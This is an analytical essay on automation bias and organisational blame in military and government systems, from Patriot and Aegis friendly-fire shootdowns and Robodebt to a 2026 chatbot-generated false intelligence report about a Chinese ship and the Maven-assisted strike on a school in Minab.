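Investigators and researchers disagreed about who was to blame. Central Command found that two batteries had misidentified the jet and that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not stopping the missile in flight. Hawley thought this judgment relied on hindsight and that the crews had acted as the Army had trained them to. These views are partly compatible, since training soldiers to trust the machine can lead them to break a launch procedure.

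### Two mistakes in 11 engagements, or in 41,000 flights

US Patriot units made 11 engagements during the invasion, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so 18 percent were mistakes. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, counted about 41,000 coalition flights in the same period. Patriot shot down about one in 20,000 of those flights.

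Both figures are correct. Friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, so even a very low rate of misclassification accounted for a large share of the engagements. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles instead of nine and nothing else had changed, only 2 of 902 engagements, or 0.2 percent, would have been mistakes, and crews who trusted the machine would have been right nearly every time.

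The board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for Iraq. In *From Reliability to Fit*, Pfaff (2026) similarly argues that forces using AI in command should ask whether the people and machines together suit their surroundings, since a reliable model can still be part of a badly matched system. By that standard, the same crew's trust in the same software can be sensible in one war and reckless in the next.

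### How the Army came to trust the automatic mode

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few friendly aircraft fly there, and the designers accepted high risks because the alternative was a nuclear strike. Before Patriot entered service in 1984, studies that Hawley took part in suggested that the mode was unsuitable against ordinary aircraft because the software handled ambiguous cases badly. In its first guidance, the Army told crews not to use the mode.

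That changed after the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used the automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrived too fast for people to handle each step. In Hawley's account, the Army considered this a great success and grew complacent, despite reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning of trouble, but the people who developed the system and its training did not act on it. The Army then gave crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people.

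His later analysis for the Army traces the shootdowns to these decisions. Designers had automated what they could and left the rest to operators, without checking whether the operators could handle it. Tests had shown that the computer sometimes misclassified tracks, but these results did not reach the crews. Training consisted largely of drills in fixed routines, and the Army often put inexperienced people in key positions. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports another reason, given in an Army briefing. Patriot officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the sky had "atrophied".

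Poor training and ignored test results are organisational weaknesses, so they seem to support the exposure claim, but part of the weakness came from confidence in the machine. Patriot's developers had assumed that automation would reduce the need for training, and the training cuts followed the system's apparent success. Hawley does not prove that this success caused the cuts. If it did, the Army's training was worse in 2003 than it would have been with a less impressive system, and the poor training was not a weakness independent of the machine.

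Hawley gave his warning in 1992, so he can't be accused of relying only on hindsight. But he had no measurements of how carefully similar crews would have worked without the automatic mode, so he cannot say how much of the crews' trust came from the software and how much from the Army's instructions.

The Army later reorganised Patriot's command in a trial, testing a new cell modelled on the control rooms of Navy ships to replace a system in which two people in a van ran the engagement. Hawley reports that crews in the 2006 test again shot down friendly aircraft in simulation, and that the conditions that lead to such mistakes were "still all-too-frequent". The unit had completed its training events without reaching the required performance, so the test can't show whether the new cell would have worked with a well-prepared crew.

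### The Navy's rules for Aegis

In their Georgetown report on automation bias, Kahn and colleagues find that Patriot and the Navy's Aegis offer nearly the same levels of automation, from manual identification to firing without human input, but that the services use them very differently.

| | Army, Patriot | Navy, Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Most automated setting | Fires unless a person halts it | Fires unless a person halts it |
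| Usual practice | Guidance from 2002 makes automatic engagement the default | Training and doctrine prefer decisions by people |
| People involved | Two in a van, linked to a battalion headquarters | Several qualified officers and sailors in a control room |
| Training | Fixed drills and trust in the system | Warnings that equipment may fail, with responsibility on the crew |

Kahn and colleagues conclude that an organisation can build automation bias into its own rules. Their evidence supports this for the Army, whose crews trusted the machine because their superiors told them to. The evidence doesn't show that the Navy's approach is safer, and the crew of USS Vincennes were working under that approach when they shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

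The two systems also work in different conditions and do different jobs. A ship has space for a large control room and carries its own communications equipment, whereas the battery that shot down the Tornado was still waiting for its communications equipment. Patriot crews in 2003 were mainly guarding against ballistic missiles, which leave less time to respond than most aircraft do. The Army may have chosen the automatic mode partly because of this task, and a Navy crew with the same task might have chosen it too.

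The Navy's written advice is also less cautious than the contrast suggests. The 1991 manual that Kahn and colleagues quote warns that IFF equipment may malfunction and tells crews to send aircraft to look at a contact that does not reply. But if time is short, it tells them to assume the contact is an enemy, which is close to what the Patriot crew did with the Tornado.

### USS Gettysburg

On December 22, 2024, a month after the Georgetown report came out, the Navy made a very similar mistake when the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 that was about to land on the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Both crew members ejected safely. Another missile from the cruiser missed a second jet by one or two plane lengths. Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing drones and cruise missiles at the ships, and the Gettysburg's crew mistook the first jet for one of the cruise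 missiles, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

The cruiser's IFF had failed repeatedly during the deployment, and the sailors on duty did not know it was not working. The data link that shared aircraft positions kept dropping out. The ship had reduced its radar coverage to let a helicopter land and restored it only shortly before firing. Some people called for a ceasefire, but others ignored the calls or did not hear them. The cruiser coordinated air defence for the whole carrier group, yet it had sailed with the group on only 7 of the previous 45 days and had not helped to plan that day's attack on the Houthis.

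U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) emphasises human causes, including too little joint training and sailors' failure to challenge one another's mistakes. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. The investigators held the captain responsible but recognised that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had left him with a poor picture of the situation.

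The Navy case closely resembles the Tornado case. In both, IFF failed without the operators knowing, communications were poor, and a crew that expected missiles mistook a friendly aircraft for one. The Patriot crew had learned to trust their machine, whereas the Navy's doctrine gave people more of the work. Neither approach seems to be enough when both the machine and the people around it lack the information needed to identify a friendly aircraft.

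The Gettysburg can also be compared with other Navy ships. A senior officer said that the IFF software problem affected other ships "across the board", and more than 30 warships took part in the wider operations. If the others had the same fault and did not fire on their own jets, something about the Gettysburg may explain the difference, such as its time away from the group. That would fit the amplification claim, because the fault would have done the most harm where teamwork was weakest. But there was only one shootdown, so bad luck is also a reasonable explanation. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million on correcting Aegis deficiencies and introduced 15 training initiatives, so it evidently does not blame either the software or the sailors alone.

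### One model of scanner, two hospitals

A study of two American hospitals comes closer to holding the machine constant, because both had bought the same model of CT scanner, which builds cross-sectional images of the body from X-rays. The sociologist Stephen Barley published the study in 1986 as *Technology as an Occasion for Structuring*. He had begun watching both radiology departments before the scanners came into use, when doctors gave the orders and technicians carried them out.

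At the hospital he called Suburban, the technicians who ran the new scanner had experience with such machines and knew more about it than several of the doctors did. The technicians tactfully taught their superiors, which embarrassed both sides. The doctors began to stay away from the scanner room, so the technicians made more of the routine decisions.

At Urban, the technicians started with less experience. Doctors told them what to do, reversed their choices and sometimes took over the controls. The technicians learned to ask before acting, which seemed to confirm that they needed supervision. They gained some independence later, but doctors kept much more authority than at Suburban.

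Barley's study is strong evidence that a machine does not determine by itself who decides. What people knew when the machine arrived, and how they treated one another in the first weeks, made a lasting difference. A headquarters that introduces targeting software might follow either path. If its analysts understand the software better than their commander does, he may stop asking questions for fear of looking ignorant, and they will end up making decisions that are formally his.

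But technicians in both hospitals eventually made more decisions than they had at first. The scanner seems to have caused this shift in both departments, while each organisation influenced how far it went. Barley studied authority and did not measure how accurately either department read its scans, so his results don't show whether judgment improved or declined.

### Whether good organisations can avoid accidents

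Barley's hospitals were free to organise themselves differently, but the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that for some technologies, no way of organising is good enough. He developed this theory in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, which grew out of his work on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.

Perrow calls a system complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot readily see. He calls it tightly coupled if one step follows another so quickly, and with so little slack, that people cannot stop a failure from spreading. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a problem in one department can wait until next week. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. In such systems, small faults will sooner or later combine into a disaster. Perrow calls this a "normal accident" because it results from the system's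 design, even if it happens rarely.

In his view, better management cannot fully solve the problem, because complexity requires people on the spot who are free to investigate and improvise, while tight coupling leaves no time for this and requires them to follow a central plan at once. Extra safety devices can make matters worse by adding new ways for parts to interact.

Hawley considers the Patriot shootdowns normal accidents in this sense. The standby order illustrates Perrow's point about safety devices. That order and the order to make launchers ready were each harmless alone, but combined with the automatic mode they caused a missile to launch. If Perrow is right, the exposure claim's prediction about sound organisations fails for such systems. His theory doesn't support the degradation claim either, because operators may reason well from what they can see and still be unable to prevent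 the accident.

Researchers at Berkeley set out to explain why some organisations with dangerous technology seemed to have so few accidents. In 1987 Gene Rochlin, who later wrote about the Vincennes, published a study of aircraft carriers with Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts. A carrier launches and lands jets on a small, crowded deck. Its crew is young, and a large share of them leave every year. They found that when work speeds up, authority passes to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank. The crew trains constantly, several people watch each landing, and even junior sailors can stop one.

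The Berkeley group called such bodies "high-reliability organisations". Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, who later popularised the idea, tell of a sailor on the carrier Carl Vinson who reported losing a tool on deck. A jet engine might have sucked it in, so the ship diverted its airborne planes to land bases until somebody found it. The next day, the sailor's superiors commended him at a ceremony. An army that responded to reports of doubtful target nominations in the same way would probably learn about more of its mistakes.

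Hawley thinks Patriot units have never met this standard, partly because the Army moves people to other jobs before they become proficient. Rapid turnover can't be the whole explanation, since aircraft carriers have it too. He also notes that several high-reliability organisations had to create subcultures that often put them at odds with their parent organisations, so an army can't expect to produce such subcultures just by issuing a new manual.

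The Truman's deployment fits poorly with the Berkeley view. Besides the jet that the Gettysburg shot down, the carrier lost two others in accidents involving its own equipment and crew. One rolled out of the hangar during a sharp turn after its brakes failed, and poor communication between the bridge and the deck crews contributed to the accident. The other went into the sea when an arresting wire failed on landing, which investigators attributed partly to inadequate maintenance, understaffing and insufficient training. The Truman also collided with a merchant ship. One deployment does not refute research on other carriers in calmer conditions, but it suggests that a crew can lose its high reliability under strain, even in the right kind of organisation.

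### False alarms in nuclear command

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose the American nuclear forces of the Cold War, which he considered a hard test for Perrow because they were as likely as any organisation to have made a dangerous technology safe. They had plentiful money, strict discipline and constant training, and they had never set off a nuclear weapon by accident.

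Sagan found a long series of close calls in the archives. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, operators at a radar station in New Jersey reported a missile launch from Cuba towards Florida. Somebody had been running a test tape simulating such an attack just as a satellite came over the horizon, and the operators confused the two. In November 1979, data from a simulated attack appeared on the live screens of the North American air-defence command as a massive Soviet strike. Officers checked directly with the radar and satellite stations, which had detected nothing.

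Sagan concluded that this record fitted Perrow's theory better. He also found that the organisations often learned little from their close calls, because people played the incidents down to protect their careers and reputations. This is a serious problem for the Berkeley researchers' explanation of safety, which depends on people reporting mistakes.

La Porte and others could reply that none of these alarms led to war. In 1979 officers doubted what the computer showed them and consulted independent sources, which is how a reliable organisation should work. I think this is a strong reply, but a close call can support either theory, depending on whether one emphasises the error or the recovery. To choose between the theories, we would need to know how often such errors nearly got past every check, and the organisations had reasons not to record that.

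The 1979 alarm shows that a useful human check requires a separate source of information and time to use it. The officers had a few minutes to consult sensors that had not produced the false picture. The crew that shot down the Tornado had no comparable second source.

### Robodebt

Slow systems can also fail badly. Between 2015 and 2019, an Australian welfare scheme that became known as Robodebt used software, with no advanced AI, to find supposed overpayments of benefits. The software compared the annual earnings employers had reported to the tax office with what people had told the welfare agency. Where the figures did not match, it could spread a person's annual earnings evenly over the 26 fortnights of the year.

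Entitlement depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, so this averaging could produce debts that people did not owe. Suppose a woman is unemployed for 13 fortnights of the year and claims benefits, then works for the other 13 at A$2,000 a fortnight and claims nothing. Under simplified rules, the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight, and it falls by 50 cents for every dollar of earnings above A$100. She earned nothing while she was claiming, so she was entitled to the full benefit. Averaging her A$26,000 over the year makes it look as if she earned A$1,000 every fortnight, which would have reduced her benefit by A$450. Over the 13 fortnights she claimed, she appears to owe A$5,850.

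The agency had used averaging before, on a smaller scale. Its officers had usually investigated a mismatch first and could ask an employer for payslips. The new scheme shifted that work to the recipients, who had to explain the mismatch online, sometimes for jobs they had left years earlier. If they did not reply or could not find the evidence, the software could calculate a debt without any officer looking at the case. Reviews rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

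Officials had reason to know that this was illegal. In late 2014 government lawyers advised that raising debts by averaging did not fit the legislation, and in early 2015 a briefing told the minister that the law would have to change. The proposal that went to the cabinet stated that no change was necessary. In 2018 an outside law firm drafted advice that the practice was unlawful, but the department left it in draft. When a tribunal ruled against averaged debts in individual cases, the department did not file appeals that might have set a public precedent. The government conceded the point in court only in November 2019. By then it had wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from more than 430,000 people.

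In 2023, a Royal Commission under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, found that automation had been a key factor in the harm because it removed the human element. But the commission mostly criticised people. It described a rushed design, officials eager to deliver savings to ministers, and dishonesty and collusion to conceal that the scheme had no legal basis. It also found that the bodies meant to oversee the government had done little to stop the scheme.

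The software calculated exactly what managers had specified, and nobody in charge deferred to it, so this was not automation bias. Some officials correctly recognised the legal problem, but others ignored or buried their advice. People in authority had decided to remove a check that used to catch mistakes, as also happened with Lavender if the officers' accounts are right.

Robodebt fits the amplification claim best. The bad rule, averaging income, was old, but officers applying it by hand could not have pursued so many people, and they would often have found the payslips that disproved a debt. Software made it easy to skip that step. Restoring staff alone would not have been enough, because an officer who averages income by hand gets the same wrong answer. The department brought staff back into parts of the process from 2017, but averaging continued for more than two years.

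### What a handful of cases can prove

Only one of these comparisons comes from an experiment, the Army's own test of its new command cell. Organisations choose their machines and how to run them, often for reasons that also affect the result. The Australian government wanted savings, so it both bought software that raised debts quickly and discouraged questions about whether the debts were real.

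Researchers also hear about organisations mainly because something went wrong or, in the case of carriers, because it so rarely did. Few of the comparisons include a good baseline without the machine. The Defense Science Board reports that in 2003 the crew of an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it, so people in cockpits were making similar mistakes. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) announced that Kuwaiti air defences had shot down three American F-15Es in March 2026, during the war with Iran. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that people familiar with the matter suspect at least one Kuwaiti fighter was involved. If they are right, a defence that included a pilot shot down more friendly aircraft in one morning than Patriot did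 in the whole of the 2003 invasion.

There are also very few incidents to compare. During the 2003 invasion, the United States operated up to 40 Patriot firing units, and four other countries operated 22 between them. American units were responsible for both shootdowns, but this is weak evidence that the other armies trained their crews better. If every unit had been equally likely to make such a mistake, American units would have been responsible for both about 42 percent of the time (40/62 × 40/62). The other units may also have had fewer missiles to engage.

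These cases can still rule out simple theories. Barley's hospitals show that the same model of machine can have different effects in different hospitals, and the Gettysburg shows that a doctrine of human decision-making does not protect a ship whose crew lacks training and information. We can't tell from these cases how much of the harm an army would avoid if it improved its organisation and kept its software.

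An experiment could better separate the effect of training from that of the machine's setting. The Army could randomly assign Patriot crews to its old training or to a course that teaches more scepticism of the system, and have half of each group work in semi-automatic mode. All the crews would face the same simulated war, with thousands of friendly flights, a few missiles and an IFF system that sometimes fails without warning. They would have to stay on duty long enough to get bored, since Major General Michael Vane, who asked Hawley to investigate the shootdowns, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

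## Two cases from 2026: a Chinese cargo ship and a school in Minab

During the war with Iran, American military staffs that use current AI tools made two serious mistakes. In the spring of 2026, US forces almost boarded a Chinese cargo ship because of a false intelligence report. On February 28, the first day of the war, they destroyed a school in the town of Minab. Most public information about both cases comes from anonymous officials, but their accounts are detailed enough to examine each step of the mistakes and ask whether the weakness was old, whether the AI tools created it, and whether they made it worse.

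### The cargo ship

An intelligence report stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. It circulated across the US military, and forces prepared to intercept the ship. On September 18, CNN published *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), which revealed how an analyst had produced the report.

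The analyst worked for Special Operations Command and had information about the ship's cargo manifest from the command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii. According to Ynetnews, which summarised CNN's findings, the analyst entered this information into a chatbot. The chatbot combined it with open sources and classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

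Four sources told CNN that the military moved towards intercepting the ship. According to Hindustan Times, two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely, found the chatbot's mistake and called off the boarding. One source said the report "almost started a war".

The chain began when a chatbot misread a ship's cargo, a kind of mistake people made long before chatbots. In 1993 American officials insisted that a Chinese freighter, the Yinhe, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, but an inspection in a Saudi port found none. Whether an unaided analyst would have made the 2026 mistake depends on what the ship was carrying, which CNN could not determine. A person might have drawn the same conclusion if the cargo was vacuum pumps, which have both nuclear and ordinary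 uses. If it was tractor parts, the chatbot probably introduced an error that no trained analyst would have made.

Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, calls the analyst's trust in the chatbot a textbook example of automation bias. That is plausible, since the analyst passed along a wrong answer without catching the error. But we can't tell whether the trust was excessive, because nobody has published how often this chatbot was right or what the analyst did to check its answer. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

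The late check shows that people still had control of the operation and used it. Keating notes that CNN's account does not explain how they discovered the error. The same safeguard would probably work next time if the military requires a second look at the intelligence before any armed boarding, but it might not if the error was caught only because one officer happened to be curious.

### What the report format hid

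Commanders rarely see the raw evidence behind an intelligence report, so they judge it by signs such as who reached the conclusion, which sources it relies on and how cautiously it is worded. Most people know that chatbots sometimes make things up, so seeing an answer in a chat window gives them a reason to doubt it. Readers lost that warning once AI had put the finding into the standard format. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* describes the result as "formatted like any other" report, and commanders treated it as accurate.

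The format also hid the gap between the evidence and the conclusion. The manifest and the signals intelligence may well have been genuine, but a chatbot had connected them. A reader who saw a finding drawn from classified sources would naturally assume an analyst had done so.

A standard report also used to be some evidence that an analyst had done the work. Suppose analysts have 100 suspicions about ships in a year, of which 10 are correct. Writing up each one by hand takes a day, and in doing so the analysts rule out 80 of the 90 false ones. Commanders receive 20 reports, and half are right. If AI writes each report in a minute and the analysts skip the day's work, commanders receive 100 reports that look like the old ones, and 90 are wrong.

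In this example, readers trust the format as much as they always did and are no more careless. Their habit was fairly sensible until reports became easy to produce, which removed the reason for the trust and turned the habit into a weakness.

Keating mentions Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged a computerised warning of an American missile launch to be false. Petrov knew his warning came from a machine, but the officers who prepared to board the ship apparently learned only at the last moment that a chatbot had supplied the main finding, so they had no reason to doubt it the way he did.

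Officials told CNN that the military has no single set of rules for verifying AI-generated information before using it in operations, and that different parts of the government use different tools under inconsistent instructions. Requiring a label on AI-assisted reports would help at first, but readers would probably stop noticing the label if nearly every report carried it. A better rule might require the writer to link each important claim to its source document, such as a cargo manifest, so that readers could check it.

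### Bad intelligence officers, with and without AI

Jacquelyn Schneider, whose wargames with cyber weapons came up earlier, began her career as an Air Force intelligence officer. She found the ship story easy to believe. "Before AI, we always had bad intel officers," she told Keating. A bad officer doesn't tell colleagues how uncertain the data are, and may not even ask about their source. With AI, Schneider said, "it's so much easier to be confident in the assessment" and much harder to see where the data came from.

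This is a clear statement of the amplification claim about the war. Schneider thinks AI makes officers' existing carelessness more convincing, to themselves as well as to others, so she doesn't excuse the technology even though it didn't make them careless.

The Wharton experiments support part of this, because access to a chatbot made people more confident. But its wrong answers made them less accurate, and most participants were presumably not careless to begin with. Schneider's account assumes the weakness is found in bad officers. If good officers also stop asking where the data came from, AI is degrading their judgment.

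Several veteran intelligence officials told CNN that AI increases the pressure on analysts to produce reports quickly, and that younger analysts who are used to the tools may trust them too readily. Both are reasons to worry about good officers as well. If the analyst had a history of unsupported reports, that would favour Schneider's view. Years of careful work before this mistake would suggest that the chatbot, or the pressure that came with it, had changed how the analyst worked.

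### The school and the number of dead

Two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds. The provincial governor said this happened at around 10:45 in the morning, about an hour after the bombing of Iran began (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). By late September the United States had still not publicly accepted responsibility, but officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told Bloomberg that some personnel knew within hours that the strike was American (published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*, 2026).

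Published death tolls differ. ProPublica used an early figure from Iranian health officials, and Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* compares later figures from Iranian state media and Amnesty International.

| Source of the count | Killed | Children | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian health officials, early | More than 165 | Most were under 12 | Not given |
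| Iranian state media | 182 | 168 | 14 |
| Amnesty International | 156 | 120 | 36 |
| Los Angeles Times, September | More than 150 | At least 123 | Not given |

State media count 48 more children than Amnesty but 22 fewer adults, so the two lists can't differ only because one is incomplete. They may use different age limits, or some victims may be in the wrong group in one of them. An early total for all the dead may also have been misreported as the number of children, since the health officials' toll of more than 165 is close to the 168 children that state media reported later. Some reports put the total near 200 but with only about 120 children, which would mean far more adults than in either detailed count. All the figures are compatible with more than 150 dead, at least 120 of them children.

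### Ten years of missed chances

The school stood on land that had been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force. Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound. By 2016 a fence separated the school from the base, and the school had its own entrance. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

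An American analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in 2019, according to *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published by the Los Angeles Times. The analyst's digital tool was not connected to the official targeting database, and the remark never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but no one corrected the database, which still listed it as a naval facility.

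That database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often depends on people typing in updates. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, described its "long-standing deficiencies". The Pentagon is years behind schedule in replacing it, and its targeting doctrine of April 2026 still treats MIDB as the authoritative source.

The New York Times reported that targeting officials were using imagery nobody had updated for seven years. If so, the images dated from about 2019, when the fence, the entrance and the playground were already there, so their age can't fully explain the mistake. Someone still needed to look at them and ask what the building was. An internet search would also have identified the school, since Albergotti notes that Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

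The record was wrong years before the war, and several reviewers failed to correct it even without the time pressure of a campaign. This is the best evidence in either case that automation exposes weaknesses already there. More time for each target might not have saved the school.

The military also knew that old records were a problem. In the mid-2010s some of its data on Syria proved to be 10 or 20 years old, and intelligence staff worked double shifts and weekends to update it. When relations with North Korea deteriorated in 2017, a similar effort to update records on several thousand targets there took more than a year. These episodes give a rough baseline, in which people working without today's software let records go out of date but sometimes updated them before a possible war.

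CNN's sources said that before the attack on Iran, critical databases flagged intelligence on some Iranian targets as severely out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" in the rush to provide targets. *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen, 2026) cites two sources who say that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. If they are right, this part of the failure was almost the reverse of automation bias, because the computer's warning was correct and people overrode it.

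The commanders could also order target vetting, an extra check on the intelligence behind each target. Pentagon doctrine makes it optional, although a former senior intelligence official called skipping it for the opening day of a war "unthinkable". Centcom, the command responsible for the Middle East, did vet targets before the attack, but the school stayed on the list.

### What Maven did

In March, Albergotti's sources told him that the site would have come from a target list people had built over decades, and that the military was using AI mostly to identify unknown or moving targets. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* instead mentions an AI-generated target list, though it calls AI's role in the strike unclear. Bloomberg's later account partly reconciles the two. People created the incorrect record, which went into the Maven Smart System along with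 other potential targets. The site was then among the targets recommended for the first day. Preparing lists of proposed targets took staff hours in earlier conflicts, but with Maven much of the work took several minutes.

The officials told Bloomberg that some Centcom personnel relied too heavily on Maven's AI. These personnel expected it to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence. It is not clear why, but the expectation was understandable, since Maven combines more than 150 data inputs and a user might easily assume that software with so much information compares one input with another. An officer who believes this will take the absence of a warning as a good sign, and may then make an error of omission by missing a problem that the software did not flag.

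CNN's sources say commanders ignored warnings, which is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's sources, who describe staff waiting for warnings that never came. The accounts could both be true if the warnings were visible in the databases but not on the Maven screens that most staff used. In that case, Maven would have made an old error harder to catch. If Maven did display the warnings and commanders dismissed them, the software would have added little to this part of the failure. Neither account establishes what the screens showed, which is probably the most important open question about Maven's role.

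Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". It also said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data. But they said that people who use tools like Maven often come to expect things that are not in the contract.

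Even if Palantir is right about its contract and Maven worked as designed, Maven may still have contributed to the strike. A night watchman who wrongly believes that the cameras will sound an alarm may stop walking the corridors, even if every camera works as the manufacturer promised. Anyone who knew of his mistake and didn't correct it would share responsibility for a burglary. Investigators would therefore need to find out what Palantir's staff and Centcom's trainers had told users about Maven's checks.

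Palantir has since changed the software. As Keating recounts, Bloomberg reported on September 22 that upgrades were meant to make Maven recheck the intelligence behind a target before recommending it. A person familiar with the work said the new functions look for anything that would disqualify a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed, and that they have already caught some anomalies.

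The upgrade suggests that an automatic check was feasible and that other doubtful records existed, but it doesn't prove that Palantir was negligent before. American courts generally refuse to accept a later repair as proof of earlier negligence, partly because accepting it would discourage repairs. The upgrade also gives Centcom's staff more reason to expect warnings. Unless they know how many bad records the new check misses, they may look even less carefully at a target it has passed.

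### A missing review of civilian harm

After an American drone strike in Kabul killed 10 civilians in August 2021, the Biden administration built up teams to prevent civilian harm. Their work included mapping the civilian surroundings of a target, assessing whether civilians were present and suggesting less dangerous ways to strike. These reviews were optional, but officials told Bloomberg they had become routine.

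Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismantled most of the teams. People with direct knowledge of the cuts told Bloomberg that he had reduced the staff of several teams by about 90 percent, to fewer than 20. Centcom's team fell from 10 people to one, though it later refilled a handful of posts. Truthout's *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* reports that the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025.

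No member of these teams reviewed the Minab site. The officials blamed the staff cuts and a decision to leave the team out of planning. They were unsure whether a review would have raised doubts about the site. A specialist looking for civilians nearby would have had a fair chance of finding the school, because it operated openly. But other reviewers had missed it for years, so nobody can be sure.

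Leaders created this weakness in the year before the war, so it was neither old nor a product of software. It could still be an indirect effect of automation if they cut the teams because they expected AI to do the work. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work, and Truthout adds that personnel now use Maven and another AI system to assess the civilian environment. But according to Truthout, the Trump administration had wanted to close the office before it took power, and Hegseth has campaigned against what he calls "stupid rules of engagement". AI therefore looks more like a later replacement for the staff than the reason for the cuts.

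The links of the two cases can be sorted as follows.

| Link | Old weakness? | Created by the machine? | Enlarged by the machine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship: someone misidentifies the cargo | Yes, in general | Yes, in this instance | Unknown |
| Ship: the analyst fails to catch the error | Yes | Unknown | Probably |
| Ship: readers trust the standard format | The habit was old but sensible | Partly | Yes |
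| School: nobody corrects the record | Yes | No | Only if Maven hid the warnings |
| School: commanders bypass warnings | Yes | No | Probably, by making a long target list possible |
| School: staff wait for Maven to flag problems | No | Partly, with whatever users had been told | Not applicable |
| School: no civilian-harm team looks | No, it dates from 2025 | Probably not | Unknown |

The chatbot's misreading of the cargo started the ship crisis, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that anyone suspected the ship before then. In the Minab case, the database would have contained the wrong record even without AI, and Centcom would have had a strong reason to use it. The Revolutionary Guard's naval division was high on its list of targets, so even a much shorter list prepared by hand might have included a building recorded as a naval facility. The ship is therefore better evidence that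 AI can cause a crisis, although the school has received far more attention as an AI disaster.

### Who gains from each diagnosis

Calling the Minab strike a human error protects the company that made Maven and the officials who bought it. Albergotti's article, which blamed human error, appeared less than three weeks after the strike, before the reports of ignored warnings and of misplaced trust in Maven. Its sources included former military officials. Bloomberg later reported that several former senior officers work for Palantir, some with high-level security clearances inside Centcom's headquarters. This doesn't make the diagnosis wrong, and the database's history supports much of it. But "human error" covers both an analyst who overlooked a fence and a general who dismissed a warning, and they do not deserve the same blame.

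Blaming AI protects the commanders who bypassed the warnings, as well as the political leaders who demanded an overwhelming attack and cut the staff who might have questioned it. It also makes the problem look easier to fix than it is, because removing every AI model from Maven would not correct a database that lists schools as military sites.

Officials can also accurately blame "outdated intelligence" without saying who was responsible. People decided not to connect the databases, pay for faster updates or wait for new images. In July, President Trump went further and told Fox News that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what happened. If the public accepted this, nobody would have to answer for the strike.

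The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a related problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). Elish argues that when a highly automated system fails, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame, even if that person had little control over what happened. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. The Army board that wanted to reprimand a Patriot director in 2003 arguably treated him this way, since the safeguard he was using had turned a preparatory order into a launch.

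The analyst in the ship case could become another example, but only a partial one, because the analyst had real control and could have read the manifest or told readers that the conclusion came from a chatbot. Superiors are responsible for supplying powerful tools without common rules for verifying their output. An organisation that punished the analyst and changed nothing else would be using the analyst's genuine mistake to hide its own failure to set those rules.

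In the Minab case, Elish's idea fits some people better than others. It might be unfair to blame a junior officer who wrongly expected Maven to flag old data and had minutes to work through a long list. Senior commanders who knew that records were out of date and approved the strikes anyway had the control that Elish's operators lack, so treating them as victims of a badly designed system would stretch the idea too far.

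In September, United Nations investigators concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". They found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. The duty to verify applies whatever software an attacker uses, so an attacker can't escape it by showing that the original mistake came from a database.

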